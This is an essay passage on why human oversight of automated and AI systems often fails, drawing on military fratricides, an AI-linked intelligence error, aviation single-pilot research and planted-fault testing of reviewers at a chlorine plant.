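The same weaknesses appeared in combat during the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the Tornado equipment that should have identified it as friendly was apparently not working. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to recognise threats but not false alarms, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the sky.

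Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was set to engage automatically, so it fired once they were ready. The officer believed the system needed a person's approval to fire, but at best a person could only have stepped in to stop it.

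Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. Retraining the crews would have addressed only part of the problem, because they also needed more time and an independent source of information.

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be just as deadly as accepting its wrong advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A test of human reviewers therefore has to count both kinds of error.

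### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the case on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

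An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) explains that the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

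Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the officers less well, because they apparently did not know a machine had produced the finding and so could not have been deferring to one. They trusted the finding because it came in a familiar format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

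A human check caught the error, but very late. The military could have made it easier to catch by requiring every report to state which findings came from AI and link each one to the original document. An officer could then have compared the claim about the cargo with the manifest before anyone sent aircraft. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output.

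### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded from similar evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can use them to justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by promising that a person will catch its errors. When the system fails, people blame that person instead of whoever bought or built it. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims without knowing why the software had flagged them would be an example.

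Interviews with workers also show that an employer can hold staff accountable for decisions they have no power to make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in health care, finance and management. Bank staff said that software approved or refused loans by itself, and they then had to explain the decision to the customer. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

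Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that poor oversight should be improved. The cadets did better than the public, and a reviewer with ten minutes and a separate gauge should do better than one with only a button to press. Green could answer that most agencies won't pay for this, which is likely true where thousands of cases arrive each day. Another reply is that human review helps people even when it catches few errors overall, because a person wrongly refused a benefit needs somebody with the power to reverse the decision. That is a good reason to keep appeals, but it doesn't show that having an official approve decisions beforehand makes a bad system safe.

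Supporters of automation object that the burden of proof is one-sided. Officials working alone also make mistakes, and an agency that must prove its software safe may keep using a worse human process for years. This seems right, so the agency should test its existing staff on the same cases. It still needs evidence that the reviewers catch errors. It is harder to say how much the rules themselves help bad systems spread, because nobody knows which systems governments would have dropped without the rules.

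### Losing the skill to check

A check that works this year may stop working as the reviewers lose practice. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the study did not capture, so loss of skill is only a possible explanation.

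Some skills fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. Reserved tasks depend mostly on this ability to keep track and notice errors. An operator who has not planned a transfer for two years may no longer notice that the planned sequence is wrong, even though they will still be able to turn the valve.

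New staff are a bigger problem because they may never learn the work. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, point out that the tasks easiest to give to AI are the routine ones through which junior workers develop judgement. They argue that employers must deliberately give reviewers enough substantive work, and enough exposure to the AI's failures, to stay competent. Their argument came from workshop discussions and they did not test it, but it is consistent with what the Polish study suggests.

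A plant could have its operators plan one transfer in ten from start to finish without seeing the agent's plan, then compare the two. This takes some time, but it keeps the operators in practice and regularly tests the agent on a small sample.

### Planting known faults

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant errors in the work they review. Airports have tested screeners this way for years, using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards shows the screener whether they found it.

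The employer needs to test reviewers with the kinds of faults that would do most harm, including omissions. At the chlorine plant, the agent's plan might give the wrong car number, leave out the leak test or recommend opening the valve when the separate gauge shows too much pressure. Someone other than the reviewers' manager should choose the faults and keep the list secret. A second lock has to keep the valve shut during the test, in case the operator approves the faulty plan.

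Suppose the reviewers catch all of 59 planted faults. If they really missed 5% of faults, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%.

The employer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If the reviewers miss one fault, the employer needs a total of 93 faults to reach the same conclusion. To show a miss rate below 1%, the employer needs 299 faults with no misses, which few sites could manage.

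The calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that one result does not affect the next. Its result applies to the reviewers as a group, not to each one. If six people share the 59 faults, each sees about ten, and a reviewer who misses one fault in five still has about a 10% chance of catching all ten.

Planted faults should also be rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) reports that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A one-day exercise full of faults will therefore make reviewers look better than they are in normal work. Planting one fault in every 200 proposals is more realistic, but 59 faults would need 11,800 proposals. A busy office might get through those in a few months, while a plant that unloads three cars a day would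 need more than ten years. A small site has to accept a more artificial test, share results with similar sites, or make a weaker claim about how reliably its operators catch faults.

The employer should time the reviews as well. If walking to the tank car and back takes four minutes and an operator approved the hose after two, he did not inspect it.

A reviewer who refuses everything will catch all 59 faults but stop the plant from working, so the test also has to include sound proposals and record how many the reviewer rejects. If reviewers refuse almost nothing in normal work, the planted faults show whether the agent is very good or the reviewers have stopped looking. At least some tests should continue past the refusal to confirm that it stops the action, because at Festus the valves stayed open even though the operators acted correctly.

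The site should use the test results to decide how to organise the work. Anthropic's testers caught less than a third as many dangerous commands after 50 requests as they did at the start, which suggests that reviewers should move to other work well before that point. Each site can find its own limit by plotting missed faults against time on shift. When reviewers miss a fault, the site should show it to them soon afterwards, have them practise on similar ones and then test them again with new faults. If retraining fails, the employer should check for problems with the screen, the workload or the task before blaming the reviewers.

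### Fewer reviews, done properly

Reviewing some proposals carefully leaves less time for others. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 proposals a month and ten are dangerous, the office can review every proposal briefly, or rank them by how much harm they could do and carefully review only the top 500.

| | Review everything | Review the gravest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 2 | 15 |
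| Total time | 333 hours | 125 hours |
| Dangerous proposals among those reviewed | 10 | 9 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 60% | 90% |
| Dangerous proposals caught | 6 | 8.1 |
| Dangerous proposals missed | 4 | 1.9 |

Reviewing only the most serious proposals takes slightly more than a third as long as reviewing all of them, and it misses less than half as many dangerous ones. Most of the remaining risk comes from the one dangerous proposal that the sorting left out, because no reviewer sees it.

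The advantage depends on how good the sorting is. If the 500 reviewed proposals included only six of the ten dangerous ones, reviewers would catch 5.4, slightly fewer than with a quick look at everything. At these detection rates, the reviewed group has to include at least seven of the ten to do better than the quick look. The office should also plant faults before the sorting step and count how many reach a reviewer. It should sort by fixed criteria, such as whether the action deletes records or sends a file outside, because an agent that misjudges an action could also misjudge how dangerous it is.

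The other 9,500 proposals go ahead without review, which is acceptable only if the agent's access is too limited to cause more than small harm, or if someone can undo the harm. If a single unreviewed proposal could open the chlorine valve, the office has set the limit in the wrong place.

### One pilot at the controls

Test results are most useful if the employer has decided beforehand what it would change in response. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides a good model. Large airliners in Europe must carry at least two pilots, and manufacturers asked whether one could fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned research into whether this would be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

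The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They also went through flights step by step, asking what the second pilot does at each point. Some of what the second pilot does is not on any checklist. For example, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) note in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that a pilot can see a colleague sweating or entering illogical commands and ask whether something is wrong. In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the available sensors were worse at detecting this.

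Waking the second pilot does not solve the problem immediately, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask. The pilot flying alone also has nobody to check his decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned.

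Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, although by then the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. The experiments were small, and the manufacturers had not supplied details of some of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the researchers could not count any benefit from them.

AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* reported in June 2025 on EASA's conclusion that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not mean that EASA proved single-pilot cruising more dangerous. EASA said it could reconsider the question if new cockpit technology first proved its benefit on normal flights with two pilots, and that it would assess the data from those flights.

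Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person can keep an expensive rule in place forever, as critics of two-person train crews complain. EASA's approach partly addresses this problem because the new technology can build up a record while the second pilot is still there.

### When to loosen or tighten a limit

A chlorine plant could follow the same approach. Before an agent may open the valve, it would run alongside the operator, recording what it would have done without affecting the transfer. By the arithmetic used for planted faults, it takes about 3,000 transfers without a dangerous error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 1,000. At three cars a day, that is almost three years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. Plants would have to pool their records and add simulated leaks and faulty gauges. Even then,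 one error in 1,000 transfers would mean about one a year at this plant, which is far too many if nothing else could prevent the error from causing a release.

A good record is therefore a weak reason to remove a person from an act that could kill people. A much better reason is a change in the equipment that makes the worst outcome impossible. Part 53 justifies lighter staffing at some reactors in the same way. If the plant replaced its large tank car with small cylinders that could not release enough gas to reach the neighbours, it could reasonably relax the rule at once.

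What an AI system is compared with matters as much as the data. Anthropic compared its classifier with an average user clicking through prompts, and on that basis made it the default for most individual and team users. EASA compared one pilot with two trained pilots working as they should. Anthropic's comparison is fair for routine coding, where the classifier replaces careless clicking. On a dangerous site, the same comparison would let a plant neglect its human check and then use the poor results to justify abolishing it. Such a plant should first repair the check and then compare the agent with the repaired version.

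Tightening a limit needs less proof than loosening it, because tightening it by mistake usually causes only some delay. A plant should go back to the stricter rule if reviewers miss a fault inserted as a test that could have released chlorine, if the agent's software changes, or if an operator stops a real release at the last moment. It can relax the rule again when new tests support doing so. Where delay is dangerous, as with a drug alert in a hospital, the employer needs to test the stricter rule too.

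Requiring more approvals after an accident can make things worse, because every extra request takes attention from the ones that matter. If an engineer's sixtieth approval of the day lets an agent delete a database, the company should remove the agent's permission to delete and send the engineer fewer requests, so that the engineer has time to read each one.
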